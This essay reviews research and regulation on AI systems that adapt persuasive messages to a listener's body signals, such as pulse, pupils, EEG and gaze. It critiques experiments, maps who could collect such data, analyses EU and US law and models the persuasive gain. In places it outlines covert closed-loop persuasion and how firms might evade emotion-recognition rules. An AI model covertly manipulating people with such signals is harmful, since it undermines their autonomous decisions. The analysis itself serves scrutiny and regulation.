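The version with readings also asked questions less often. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the version without readings. The chatbot could write only two sentences at a time, so a question took up about half of a reply. One reply without readings consisted of two rhetorical questions about whether AI art could have value, while a reply with readings stated that AI tools weaken students' independent learning and gave a reason. Conversations with readings were 0.77 turns shorter on average.

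Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade largely by supplying checkable claims, and a chatbot that asks fewer questions has more room for claims. This could explain part of the result without any role for the listener's body. Wei and colleagues mention reply style as a possible explanation but did not test it. An experimenter could test this by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask fewer questions.

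The version with readings may also have benefited from planning. It labeled the person's supposed state and its own tone, which the other version had no reason to do. Language models often write better when they work out an approach before answering, and this may help even if the approach is based on a wrong guess about the listener.

### The missing sham-signal control

A full experiment with a sham-signal control would randomly assign conversations to four versions:

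- **Plain:** the chatbot gets no readings and no instructions to adapt.
- **Instructions only:** it must infer the person's state from their words and adapt to it.
- **Sham:** it gets the same instructions, plus readings from someone else.
- **Real:** it gets the same instructions, plus the listener's own readings.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Real persuades more than the other three | The sensor adds persuasion. Its added advantage is the gap between real and the better of the two versions without readings |
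| Real and sham do equally well, and both beat the versions without readings | Having numbers to respond to changes the writing for the better, but the numbers need not be true |
| Real, sham and instructions only do equally well, and all beat plain | The instructions caused the gain, and any chatbot could have them |
| Real beats sham but only matches plain | Wrong readings do harm, and correct ones don't help |
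| Sham beats real | The model responds to true readings in a way that backfires, for example by abandoning an argument that was working |
| All four do equally well | The Adelaide result was probably chance, provided the new experiment is large enough |

The Adelaide experiment compared only the real and plain conditions, so its result fits any of the first three rows. The fourth row is also a serious possibility, because messages tailored to the wrong person did worse than general ones in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

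The choice of sham signal also matters, because random numbers might include impossible heart rates, and the model might react to them. Another person's readings, rescaled to the listener's resting average, would look normal. The experimenter could also replay the listener's own readings from an earlier conversation. That would preserve how strongly the listener's body usually reacts and remove only the information about the present moment, which is what physiological adaptation is supposed to add.

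Researchers already use such controls when people try to influence their own bodies. *Exploring Biofeedback with a Tangible Interface Designed for Relaxation* (2018) compared a breathing guide that followed the user's heart rate with one that ran at a fixed pace, partly to test whether measuring the heart was useful. In *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025), people received real or sham feedback about their brain waves. The two groups reported similar control over the feedback and were equally likely to suspect that it was random. These results were nearly four times as likely if the groups felt the same as if they differed, which is moderate evidence that the sham was convincing.

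Replacing the body signal with a different one is easier when the chatbot is hidden, because the listener never sees the signal. The experimenter would only have to swap the data before it reached the model. Everything else could stay the same, including the headset, the instructions and the conversation.

### How much 24 people can show

The Adelaide results would be imprecise even with a perfect control. The confidence interval for the extra movement in opinions runs from almost nothing to more than a full step on the scale. The method used to calculate it also tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when a study has only a few dozen participants, unless analysts correct for this. The two versions differed by 13 in the number of conversations in which people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's. Small studies that find a clear effect usually overestimate its size.

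The topics add more uncertainty because nobody could debate the same opinion twice, so each person discussed different subjects with and without readings. Someone may have a firm view on AI art and a looser one on the cost of living, and with 24 people the looser views could easily fall more often in one condition. Wei and colleagues adjusted for how strongly people felt at the start and for the order of the conversations, and the estimate barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.54. The adjustment can't account for other differences between subjects, such as the quality of the arguments.

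The order of the first two conversations was also unbalanced, with more people getting one version first. Adjusting for this reduced the gain in persuasiveness ratings slightly, from 1.42 to 1.34.

It is unclear whether the result would carry over to a stronger chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and the two-sentence limit kept it from giving the long, fact-filled replies that work best. A newer model might make better use of the readings. It might also gain less from them, because its ordinary replies would already be much more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo's, which were rated 2.33 out of 7.

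### Telling people about the sensors

After the announcement, the advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the confidence interval included zero. Ratings of both versions fell. Wei and colleagues report average ratings of 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12 for the four conversations in order, adjusted for whether the chatbot had readings. Tiredness would usually cause a gradual decline, but these ratings rose slightly and then dropped at the announcement.

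The published averages imply that the rating of the version without readings fell from 2.33 to about 1.9, and that of the version with readings from 3.75 to about 2.2. The version without readings was rated lower even though it never had access to anyone's body, but people had come to believe that it did. The larger drop may mean that knowing about the sensors cancelled the sensing version's advantage. Ratings near the bottom of the scale also leave less room for a difference between versions, and an unusually large first result tends to shrink when researchers repeat the measurement, regardless of what people have learned in between.

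Everyone heard the announcement at the same point, so the experiment can't separate its effect from other changes halfway through the session. Participants can't be made to forget what they were told, so a better design would tell a randomly chosen half at the start and the other half at the end.

Although the ratings changed after the announcement, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect of the readings on opinions changed, though a study of this size could miss even a substantial change. People may judge a persuader more harshly after learning its methods and still be just as easy to persuade.

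Carrella and colleagues tested a related warning on 1,767 people across three larger studies, and it also made no meaningful difference to how persuasive people rated political adverts. Each person saw five adverts that didn't match their personality, five that did, and five matching ones with a pop-up explaining that someone had probably tailored the advert to them. The studies were large enough to detect a 5% drop in rated persuasiveness at least 94% of the time. Disclosing sensors could have a stronger effect, because a pop-up about the style of an advert is less personal than hearing that a machine is watching your pupils while it argues with you.

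Believing that a system reads the body can also make it seem better. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would read their physiology through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. The AI did not exist, and everyone got the same difficulty. The story raised expectations in both experiments (369 and 100 people). In the smaller one, people also rated their own performance more highly, though their error rates did not change significantly. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even after hearing that it would do a poor job of helping them.

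So the same belief improved ratings of a puzzle assistant and seems to have lowered ratings of a debating opponent. This makes sense if people welcome a machine that adapts to help them but distrust one that adapts to beat them. A persuasive AI disguised as a helper might therefore lose little, or even gain, if people were told about its sensors. No experiment has tested this.

People also learned very little from disclosure. One participant knew that the chatbot was using body signals but could not tell how. Wei and colleagues propose a permanent indicator that shows when an agent is using the data, a log that auditors can inspect, and an off switch that lets the user keep using the service. The switch would have to remove the instructions to adapt as well as the readings, since the instructions might account for some of the persuasive effect.

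### Pictures and films that follow the brain

Adapting pictures avoids some of the problems of adapting an argument, because people react to a picture in a fraction of a second and EEG can record the reaction. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to steer images towards a chosen brain response. The system shows several images and measures how closely the response to each one resembles the target. It then becomes more likely to show the images that came closest and others like them, and repeats the cycle. It can also generate new images by blending the successful ones.

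Most of the tests replaced real viewers with software that predicts EEG from an image. In a live test, ten people memorised a target picture for a minute and then looked at a series of other pictures for five seconds each, while 59 electrodes recorded their brain activity. Viewers' ratings of how closely the pictures resembled the target rose over ten rounds. Four people's recordings were too poor for the analysis that compared EEG scores with those ratings. Measuring how much the EEG contributed would require a sham group whose pictures were based on someone else's recordings.

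The test that sounds closest to emotional manipulation used viewers' ratings, not EEG, to choose which picture to show next. Viewers saw each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. Any recommendation system does something similar when it shows people more of what they have said they like. The result is evidence that repeated feedback can find more pleasant pictures, but the test did not examine whether a brain signal could do the same.

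The matching test also required a known target. The researchers had chosen the picture, so the system could compare each new brain response with the target response. To change a belief, a persuader would need a recorded brain response that reliably appears when a person comes to agree with something, and nobody has identified one. Li and colleagues also point out that quite different images can produce similar EEG responses, so even a perfect match would not guarantee the intended experience.

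Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema*, built a system that redraws a film as it plays. The system measures how varied the viewer's EEG signal is and compares this with the viewer's average. A signal more varied than usual shifts the picture towards one visual style, such as an abstract pastel painting, and a less varied one shifts it towards another. The further the signal is from average, the stronger the shift, and an average signal leaves the film unchanged. The plot and dialogue stay the same.

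The system redraws about 15 frames a second. A change in the EEG begins to affect the screen within roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds, but takes up to two seconds to show fully because each measurement covers the last two seconds of signal. Adaptive video can therefore be generated fast enough to use for persuasion. Interpreting the signal is harder, and the team did not check whether variety in the EEG reflects interest, emotion or anything else about the viewer's experience of the film.

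Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also ran no study with viewers. Their demonstrations used EEG recorded earlier, so the film responded to the EEG but could not affect it, which is only half of a closed loop. They call for experiments that compare active with sham EEG, a control that the Adelaide experiment lacked.

Chatbots that respond to EEG are at a similarly early stage. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) describes NeuroChat, a tutor that estimates a student's engagement from their brain waves and adjusts the difficulty, style and pace of its explanations. Gherman and Zander (2025) worked on an earlier step in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, testing whether EEG can reveal how people react to moral statements and errors as they read.

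*Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing a model that adapts to EEG and eye movements with a standard one. The adaptive model would have strategies for each state, such as offering a surprising fact to a distracted reader, while the standard model would not change its responses. The adaptive model could therefore do better because of its strategies, even if the EEG had not identified the right moments to use them.

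### Help timed by the skin

A controlled trial of an AI assistant shows how easily an effect can be wrongly credited to a sensor. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people general-knowledge questions while measuring their skin conductance and mouse movements. When either measure suggested that someone was struggling, a pop-up offered help, and a small language model explained whichever part of the question the person selected.

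Each participant answered 20 questions under each of three rules for adjusting how readily the system offered help. The aligned rule made offers more likely after someone answered incorrectly without help, and less likely after someone refused help and answered correctly. The misaligned rule did the opposite, and the random rule made arbitrary adjustments.

| Rule | Correct answers | Explanations accepted, out of 20 questions |
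|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 62% | 9.8 |
| Random | 55% | 6.8 |
| Misaligned | 51% | 6.0 |

The paper presents this as evidence that help works better when it fits a person's mental state. But the system used skin conductance and mouse movements under all three rules. The rules differed in how the system learned from people's answers and from their acceptance of help, neither of which is a body signal. The system also knew in advance whether each question was easy or hard.

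People accepted about three more explanations under the aligned rule than under the random rule, and got about 1.4 more questions right. Much of the gain may come from receiving more help. The paper's headline improvement of 21 points is larger because it compares the aligned rule with an opening round in which people scored 41% without help.

A sham control would work here too. The system could keep the aligned rule but receive someone else's skin conductance. If people scored as well as before, the mouse and the answers would have been enough without the sensor.

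### Games that react to the player

Game designers have the longest record of adapting content to body signals. *Multimodal vs. Unimodal Physiological Control in Videogames for Enhanced Realism and Depth* (2014) lists early examples. In a modified version of *Half-Life 2*, the player's heart rate and skin conductance changed the character's speed, hearing and weapons. A version of Pong adjusted its difficulty to the player's estimated anxiety, and a racing game changed the fog, the steering and the car's speed according to the player's arousal.

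Some of these games have outperformed versions that ignore the body. According to *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025), a horror game called *Caroline*, which adjusts its difficulty to the player's heart rate, motivated players more than a version that did not adapt. But players may find changing difficulty more interesting than fixed difficulty even when the changes are unrelated to their heart rate. Testing this would require a version whose difficulty followed another player's heart rate.

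People's beliefs about whether a system is adapting to them can also influence these comparisons. Kosch and colleagues describe experiments by Alena Denisova and colleagues in which players found a game more immersive when they were falsely told that it was adapting to their performance. In another experiment, a version of Tetris did adapt to players' performance and eye movements, and the bricks fell at different speeds for players who knew this and players who did not.

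*Development of Biofeedback Mechanisms in a Procedural Environment Using Biometric Sensors* (2013) addressed part of this problem. It compared three versions of a game, one without biofeedback, one with visible biofeedback effects and one with hidden effects, and asked players which version they had played. A persuasion experiment should end with the same question, so that listeners who guessed that the chatbot was reading their pulse are not counted as unaware.

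Motivation to keep playing might help a persuader hold someone's attention, but none of these games tried to change what players thought.

### Questions timed by the eyes

The clearest evidence that reacting to a person's body can influence a decision comes from experiments without any AI content. They use eye gaze, which is partly voluntary, unlike a pulse, but which glasses could track during a conversation. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021) describes how Philip Pärnamets and colleagues asked people moral questions, such as whether murder is ever justifiable, and showed two possible answers on a screen. A computer secretly picked one answer as its target. It waited until the person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, then required the person to decide.

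People chose the target in 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This excludes the 16% of trials in which the person's gaze never met the conditions within three seconds. Someone who strongly prefers the other answer tends to keep looking at it, so excluding these trials removes many of the cases in which the method failed. With every trial included, the figure was 54%. In a later experiment, which used moral questions that split people almost evenly, it was 52%.

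Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, applied the same method to gambles in two experiments with 217 students, who could win real money. Each student chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number, and the computer adjusted the amounts after every choice until the two options were equally attractive. When the computer interrupted students as they looked at the gamble, they valued 100 guaranteed points the same as a 50% chance of 266. When it interrupted them as they looked at the safe option, the gamble had to offer 283 points to be equally attractive.

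When one option was obviously better, the students picked it more than 95% of the time, so they weren't choosing blindly. They had looked at the target more recently, but not for longer overall. Le Pelley and Newell suggest that people gather evidence faster for whatever they are looking at, so they are leaning towards it when they are interrupted.

These experiments avoid the confusion in the Adelaide study because the options and instructions were the same whichever option the computer favoured, and only the timing changed. An AI shopping assistant could use the method by asking "shall I order it?" while the customer is looking at the product. But the effect is small. The gamble's value shifted by about 6%, and the 52% result means two more choices in every hundred than chance would give. The method also seems to require someone who is undecided. Falandays's experiment with evenly split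 moral questions also included questions not chosen for balance, on which people were likely to have a clear preference, and on those the timing made no detectable difference.

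## Who could get the signals and use them

A persuader needs access to someone's body signals while talking to them. One team at Adelaide University controlled the headset, the software and the chatbot. Outside a laboratory, the company that measures someone's pulse is usually not the company talking to them.

| Who | Body signals they could get | How quickly | How many people | Control over persuasive content |
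|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of watches and bands | Pulse, movement, sometimes skin conductance | Seconds on the device, often minutes elsewhere | Hundreds of millions | Mostly health prompts, but Google also runs an assistant and sells adverts |
| Makers of earbuds | Voice, and pulse in a few models | Seconds | Very many for voice, far fewer for pulse | Whatever their assistant says |
| Makers of smart glasses | Voice and head movement, and pupils if a camera faces the eye | Seconds | Millions | High, through the built-in assistant |
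| Makers of headsets | Gaze, pupils, head and hand movement | A fraction of a second | Probably a few million headsets with eye cameras | Almost total |
| Apps with health permissions | Whatever the user agrees to share | Usually minutes | Anyone who agrees | High inside the app |
| Websites using a camera | A rough pulse, facial expression | Tens of seconds | Anyone who switches the camera on | High on the page |
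| Employers | Whatever the equipment they issue records | Seconds to days | Their own staff | Training, instructions and internal messages |
| States | Police, border or health data, and data they can demand from companies | Mostly after the event | Potentially everyone | High where the state runs the media |

### Watches and the apps connected to them

More people wear watches than any other device that reads the body, but outside companies rarely get the readings live. An iPhone app with permission to read a user's health records receives measurements the watch has already stored, which can be minutes apart when the user isn't exercising. An app on the watch can get a reading every few seconds by starting a workout session, and many Garmin watches can broadcast the wearer's pulse to nearby devices about once a second. Wearers can therefore already share their live pulse with a chatbot if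 they want to, but someone trying to persuade them covertly would need a pretext for getting that access.

Consumer products already combine body signals with AI assistants for exercise. Meta's Oakley Vanguard sports glasses, on sale since October 2025, let a runner with a Garmin watch ask Meta's assistant for their heart rate. The same month, Google began testing a health coach in the Fitbit app that uses its Gemini model to suggest what to do next, based on the wearer's recorded activity and sleep. The coach is meant to change behaviour using body signals, although those signals change slowly and the user has asked for the advice.

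The app stores restrict what outside developers can do with such data. Apple's review guidelines forbid apps from using health, fitness or facial-mapping data for advertising or marketing. Google's policy for Health Connect, the Android service through which apps share health records, forbids using the records to serve adverts, including personalised ones.

These rules stop a shoe company from buying a runner's pulse data, but they were written for advertising. It is less clear whether they cover a companion app that uses pulse readings to keep someone talking, or an app whose chatbot makes political arguments that no one paid for. The stores also rely on developers to be honest about what happens to data after it leaves the phone. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with advertisers,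 including Facebook, after promising to keep it private.

App store rules also don't bind the owners of the stores. Google has a watch, an assistant and the world's largest advertising business. To win approval to buy Fitbit, it promised the European Commission in 2020 to keep European users' Fitbit health data out of Google Ads for ten years. The promise covers which adverts people see, so it may not stop an assistant from changing its tone when the wearer's pulse rises.

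### Cameras, glasses and headsets

A camera can measure a pulse without any wearable. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the face and very slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can detect this rhythm in video. Researchers at MIT showed in 2010 that a basic webcam was enough. The method needs fairly steady light and a face that isn't moving much. It also needs video of several heartbeats, so a website could get a reading for each turn of a conversation but not for each sentence.

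Browsers require a site to get the user's permission before it can use the camera, and most people would refuse a shop that asked for no reason. A video call with an AI tutor or sales agent gives them a reason to agree. Apple's ban on using facial data for marketing covers apps in its store but not ordinary websites, so it wouldn't apply to a site that estimated pulse during such a call.

Headsets have the best combination of signals and control, because their cameras track the eyes and their software draws everything the wearer sees. That is enough to repeat the gaze experiments, in which a computer chose when to ask for a decision. Whether an app could do this depends on the gaze data the manufacturer shares. Apple does not tell Vision Pro apps where a wearer is looking until the wearer selects something by tapping their fingers together. Apple itself could still build such a system, and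 other manufacturers can set looser rules.

Glasses reach more people than headsets with eye cameras, but they sense less. Meta has sold seven million pairs, according to The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026). These Ray-Ban and Oakley models have microphones and outward-facing cameras but no cameras pointed at the wearer's eyes. They can pick up the wearer's voice and surroundings, but they can't track pupils as the glasses worn by Rosenberg's man in the coffeehouse did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, reports that the company is testing a "super-sensing" prototype.

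### Employers and states

An employer can require staff to wear a device, which no advertiser can do. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats, which measure breathing, skin conductance or pulse variability. Employers mostly want this data to manage people, and it usually goes into a report for a supervisor. But an employer also chooses the training videos and internal messages that staff must see. In a country that doesn't ban emotion recognition at work, it could record how workers react to its arguments before a union vote and revise those arguments in response.

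Budapest Bank used software to detect emotion in the voices on recorded customer service calls and find dissatisfied customers, and staff used the results to choose whom to ring back. The software also assessed the bank's employees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that in 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this broke several principles of EU data protection law and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The bank analysed the calls after they had ended, so this was a form of timing and not a closed loop within a conversation.

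States have the widest powers to demand data, but there is little public evidence of any state using body signals to persuade. The nearest case is from Hefei, China, where a research institute published and soon deleted a description of monitoring software in July 2022, according to news reports. The software was meant to measure Communist Party members' attention and loyalty during political education from their facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductance. The reports did not describe it adapting the lessons to these signals, though the same data could be used for that.

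### What the patents describe

News stories about emotion-sensing patents often confuse patent applications, granted patents and products. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that Meta had been granted a patent on a system that tracks its owner's mood. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the document as US 2026/0182881, an application that Meta filed in December 2025. The US patent office publishes most applications about 18 months after their earliest filing date, whether or not an examiner has approved them. Meta had filed a provisional application in December 2024, so the July 2026 publication was routine.

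The system described records its owner's speech during the day through glasses, a watch, a phone or a smart speaker. An AI model estimates mood from words, tone, pace, sighs and laughter, then links each estimate to the time, the place and what the owner was doing. Some versions also use pupil size, blink rate, eye moisture and how the owner uses their phone. The system logs each estimate with the evidence for it, such as the harsh words that led it to infer anger.

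The application also describes a workout coach that goes easier on someone who seems discouraged and may "admonish" someone who seems to be slacking. This is a closed loop with a persuasive aim, though only to get the user to exercise. The Hacker News notes that the three independent claims, which define the invention most broadly, concern the emotional analysis, and that the coaching appears only in claims that build on them. A patent on those terms would also cover mood analysis for other purposes. The Hacker News describes mood summaries and coaching as the uses and doesn't mention advertising.

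Meta has not announced such a product. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company often files patents on concepts that "may or may not be implemented" (*Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*, 2026).

Earlier patents are a reason to take that answer seriously. In 2018 Amazon received a patent on a voice assistant that detects a cough or an unhappy tone and can respond with a matching ad, such as one for cough drops. Spotify received one in 2021 on choosing audio by the emotion in a listener's voice. It said it had never used the technology and had no plans to. Both patents got further than Meta's application, but neither is known to have led to the product described.

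Amazon did sell a simpler form of emotion sensing in its Halo wristband, which from 2020 told wearers how they sounded to other people, based on the pitch and pace of their speech. It discontinued the Halo line in 2023. Companies are still filing patents, and The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia alongside Meta as companies interested in data on how people feel at work. Patents show what a company has thought about, but they are poor evidence that the technology works, because examiners don't test whether software can recognise sadness.

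### The European rules

Five rules in the EU's AI Act bear on persuasion that uses body signals. The dates below include the changes that the European Parliament and the Council signed in July 2026, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Rule | Applies from | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 | Any AI system, with or without sensors, that seriously distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Influence too mild to cause significant harm |
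| Ban on exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation | 2 February 2025 | Systems that take advantage of children or people in poverty, for example, with the same test of harm | A passing mood, and loneliness that isn't tied to a listed situation |
| Ban on inferring emotion at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Staff, job applicants, pupils and students | Customers, inference from text, detection of pain or fatigue, medical and safety uses |
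| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Consumer products, games, shops | Inference from text, some police uses |
| Duties on high-risk systems, such as risk management and documentation | 2 December 2027 | Emotion recognition outside work and education | Most systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly |

The amendments postponed the last of these duties from August 2026. They also added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, but those concern sexual images and child abuse material.

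Rosenberg asked regulators to ban real-time loops that optimise persuasion. None of these rules does that, though the ban on manipulation comes closest. A regulator would have to show that the technique worked below the person's awareness or was purposefully manipulative or deceptive, that it appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, that they decided something they would not otherwise have decided, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. The virtual couple in the coffeehouse are plainly deceptive, and a man who buys a car he can't afford has suffered a real loss. A hidden system that shifts a million people's views on a tax question by one point could matter more to a country, but a regulator would find it much harder to show significant harm to anyone.

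The narrower rules depend on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which is AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law does, because it doesn't require that the data can identify someone. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidance counts physiological characteristics and keystrokes as biometric data. Under the same draft, a smartwatch whose AI detects feelings from heart rate is high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

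The Adelaide chatbot would fit this definition because it was instructed to infer the listener's state from their pulse and pupils. A commercial system might not need to infer a state. Its developers could train it on past conversations to pick whichever reply tends to produce a sale at a given pulse, without the software representing the listener as angry or pleased. The company could then argue that it had not built an emotion recognition system. The best counterargument is that predicting a purchase means inferring an intention, which the definition also covers. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act never explains what an intention is, and the law firm Hogan Lovells advises clients to consider carefully whether an inferred state counts as an emotion or intention.

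Written text is a larger gap. All three emotion rules cover a chatbot that infers from someone's pulse that they are furious, but none covers a chatbot that infers it from what they type. The evidence on wearables suggests that words are often the better guide, so the rules are stricter about the weaker source. One reason for this is that people can choose what they type but not how fast their heart beats. Still, a company could avoid the emotion rules by dropping the sensor, and it might lose little persuasive power.

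In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that the duty to inform requires whoever operates the system to notify everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. One example is a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The Act does not require the notice to explain why, so a glasses company could comply with one sentence during set-up. The wearer might not connect that sentence with the way the assistant argues months later.

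Other EU laws fill part of this gap. Data protection law requires companies to disclose why they process personal data, and generally requires explicit consent if the data reveal something about someone's health, as pulse readings may. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting adverts with profiles built on such sensitive data, and since October 2025 a separate regulation has done the same for political advertising online. These bans apply to adverts, so they may not cover an assistant's own product recommendations if nobody pays for them.

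The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of enforcing the Act for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI that forms part of the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order a company to keep its data. A listener cannot notice a hidden loop, but an inspector with the logs could see which readings went into the model and what came out.

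### State laws in America

The United States has no general federal law on body signals. The federal health privacy law covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but normally doesn't apply to a smartwatch maker or a chatbot company, so most protection comes from the states.

The best-known state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. People can sue under it for $1,000 or more if a company collects their biometric identifiers without written consent. The law defines these identifiers as fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. It protects people from being recognised, so it could fail to cover a persuader that measures pulse, sweat or pupil width, which doesn't need to recognise anyone.

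At least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws, and each defines it differently:

- **Colorado** (August 2024) includes signals from the brain and from the nerves in the rest of the body, but only if someone uses them, or intends to use them, for identification.
- **California** (January 2025) has no such condition. It excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, and it gives people a right to limit the use of the data instead of requiring companies to ask first.
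- **Montana** (October 2025) requires consent, but excludes the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as widening pupils and breathing rate.
- **Connecticut** (July 2026) requires consent and covers only the central nervous system, which means the brain and spinal cord.

An EEG headband that sent data to a chatbot would therefore be covered by the laws of California, Montana and Connecticut, but not by Colorado's if the company never used the recordings to identify anyone. A smartwatch would mostly fall outside all four laws. Skin conductance is less clear. The sympathetic nerves control sweating directly, so a Californian could argue that a sweat sensor measures nerve activity, while the company would reply that it measures moisture.

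Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, is less famous but probably more useful here. It covers vital signs and measurements of bodily functions. A company must get consent to collect them unless it needs them for something the customer has requested, and the request for consent must describe specifically how the company will use the data. That goes further than the European notice about emotion recognition. The exception is the law's weak point, because a company that sells "an assistant that adapts to how you feel" could claim that it needs the data to provide what the customer requested.

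### Where sensing and control meet

Immersive headsets give a persuader more control than any other setting. The platform's owner can measure gaze in a fraction of a second, put a virtual person in the room, and alter the scene without the wearer having anything to compare it with. However, their influence is limited because few people use them and users don't wear them all the time.

Glasses with an AI assistant offer less control but more opportunity, since people wear them in shops and at work. Meta has both an AI assistant and an advertising business. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, though not in the EU, Britain or South Korea. It uses their words but not their physical reactions. Adding tone of voice would need no new hardware, but measuring pupils would need eye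 cameras and measuring pulse would need a link to a watch.

By contrast, companion apps, in which people talk to an AI character as a friend or partner, have no sensors of their own beyond the phone's microphone and camera. But their users come back daily, confide in the character, and might well share their heart rate if it asked. The app could also use months of conversations to calibrate an emotion detector to one person. However, sensors would add less information about someone who already tells the companion everything.

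The people most exposed are those who can't easily refuse the sensor or who have particular reason to trust the AI's voice. Those who can't easily refuse include workers outside the EU, students whose schools issue headsets, and patients who depend on a monitor or a brain implant, whose readings may be far better than a watch's. Those with particular reason to trust the voice include children and lonely adults who talk to an AI companion every evening. The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting age would protect children only where significant harm is likely, and lonely adults have less protection because the Act doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability. People who say little to their devices are also exposed, because a sensor adds most when there are few words to go on.

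## Estimating the size of the advantage

However a persuader gets a body signal, the signal can only help it choose what to send. The signal's value therefore depends on how much the available messages differ in persuasiveness given the listener's present state, and on how much better the persuader can choose among them with the signal than without it.

### A formula for the added advantage

Suppose a chatbot drafts K replies at some point in a conversation and sends one. The effect of each draft on the listener has three parts:

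effect = general quality + fit with this person + fit with this moment

General quality is the effect the draft would have on an average listener. Personalisation tries to exploit fit with the person. Fit with the moment is the state-dependent effect, and only this part requires the chatbot to know the listener's current condition. Let S be the standard deviation of fit with the moment. If S is 2 points, a typical draft does about 2 points better or worse at this moment than it usually does with this person.

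The chatbot predicts how well each draft fits the moment and sends the one with the highest predicted fit. Let R0 be the correlation between predicted and true fit when the chatbot has only the conversation, and R1 the correlation when it also has the sensor data. A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing, and 1 means they track the true fit perfectly.

Five numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have a largest value of 1.16 on average. This expected maximum, c, is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. So with five drafts, the most promising one has a prediction 1.16 standard deviations above average. Because the predictions are only partly right, its true lead is smaller by the factor R, which makes the gain from choosing c × S × R. The sensor adds the difference between choosing with it and choosing without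 it:

added advantage = c × S × (R1 − R0)

The formula assumes that the drafts are equally good on average and that their fits are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Real messages would break all of these assumptions to some extent. For instance, if a good mood makes every draft work better, the shared part of the improvement doesn't help in choosing between them. A correlation of 0.5 between the drafts' fits cuts the advantage by about 30%. A few messages that work extremely well in rare states would make the advantage larger than the formula predicts, since a bell curve makes such extremes uncommon.

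### A worked example

Take five drafts, S = 2 points and R0 = 0.3. Choosing on the basis of the conversation alone gains 1.16 × 2 × 0.3, or 0.70 points. Now add a sensor whose predictions would have a correlation of 0.2 with the true fit if the chatbot had nothing else. If its information is independent of what the words reveal, the squares of the correlations add:

R1 = √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36

The sensor raises the gain from choosing to 0.84 points on a 100-point scale, an increase of about 0.14 points. If the listener's words revealed nothing, R0 would be 0 and the same sensor would add 0.47 points. Perfect reading, with R1 = 1, would add 1.6 points for a chatbot that already had the conversation.

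Most of these inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts, K | 5 | Assumed |
| Expected maximum, c | 1.16 | Follows from K |
| Spread of state-dependent effects, S | 2 points | Assumed, with indirect measurements to compare it with |
| Accuracy from words, R0 | 0.3 | Assumed |
| Accuracy of the sensor alone | 0.2 | Assumed, though measured accuracy of wearables limits it |
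| Independence of sensor and words | Complete | Assumed, and favourable to the sensor |

The figure of 0.2 for the sensor is less pessimistic than it looks. Skin-conductance models can tell whether a new person is calm or agitated about 70% of the time at best. If the two states are equally likely, a wristband with that accuracy has a correlation of 0.4 between its judgement and the truth. If agitation accounts for a quarter of the variation in which message fits the moment, the correlation between the wristband's judgement and the fit is 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2. Even reaching 0.2 requires the chatbot to know exactly how agitation changes the effect of each draft.

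### How much the effects of messages vary

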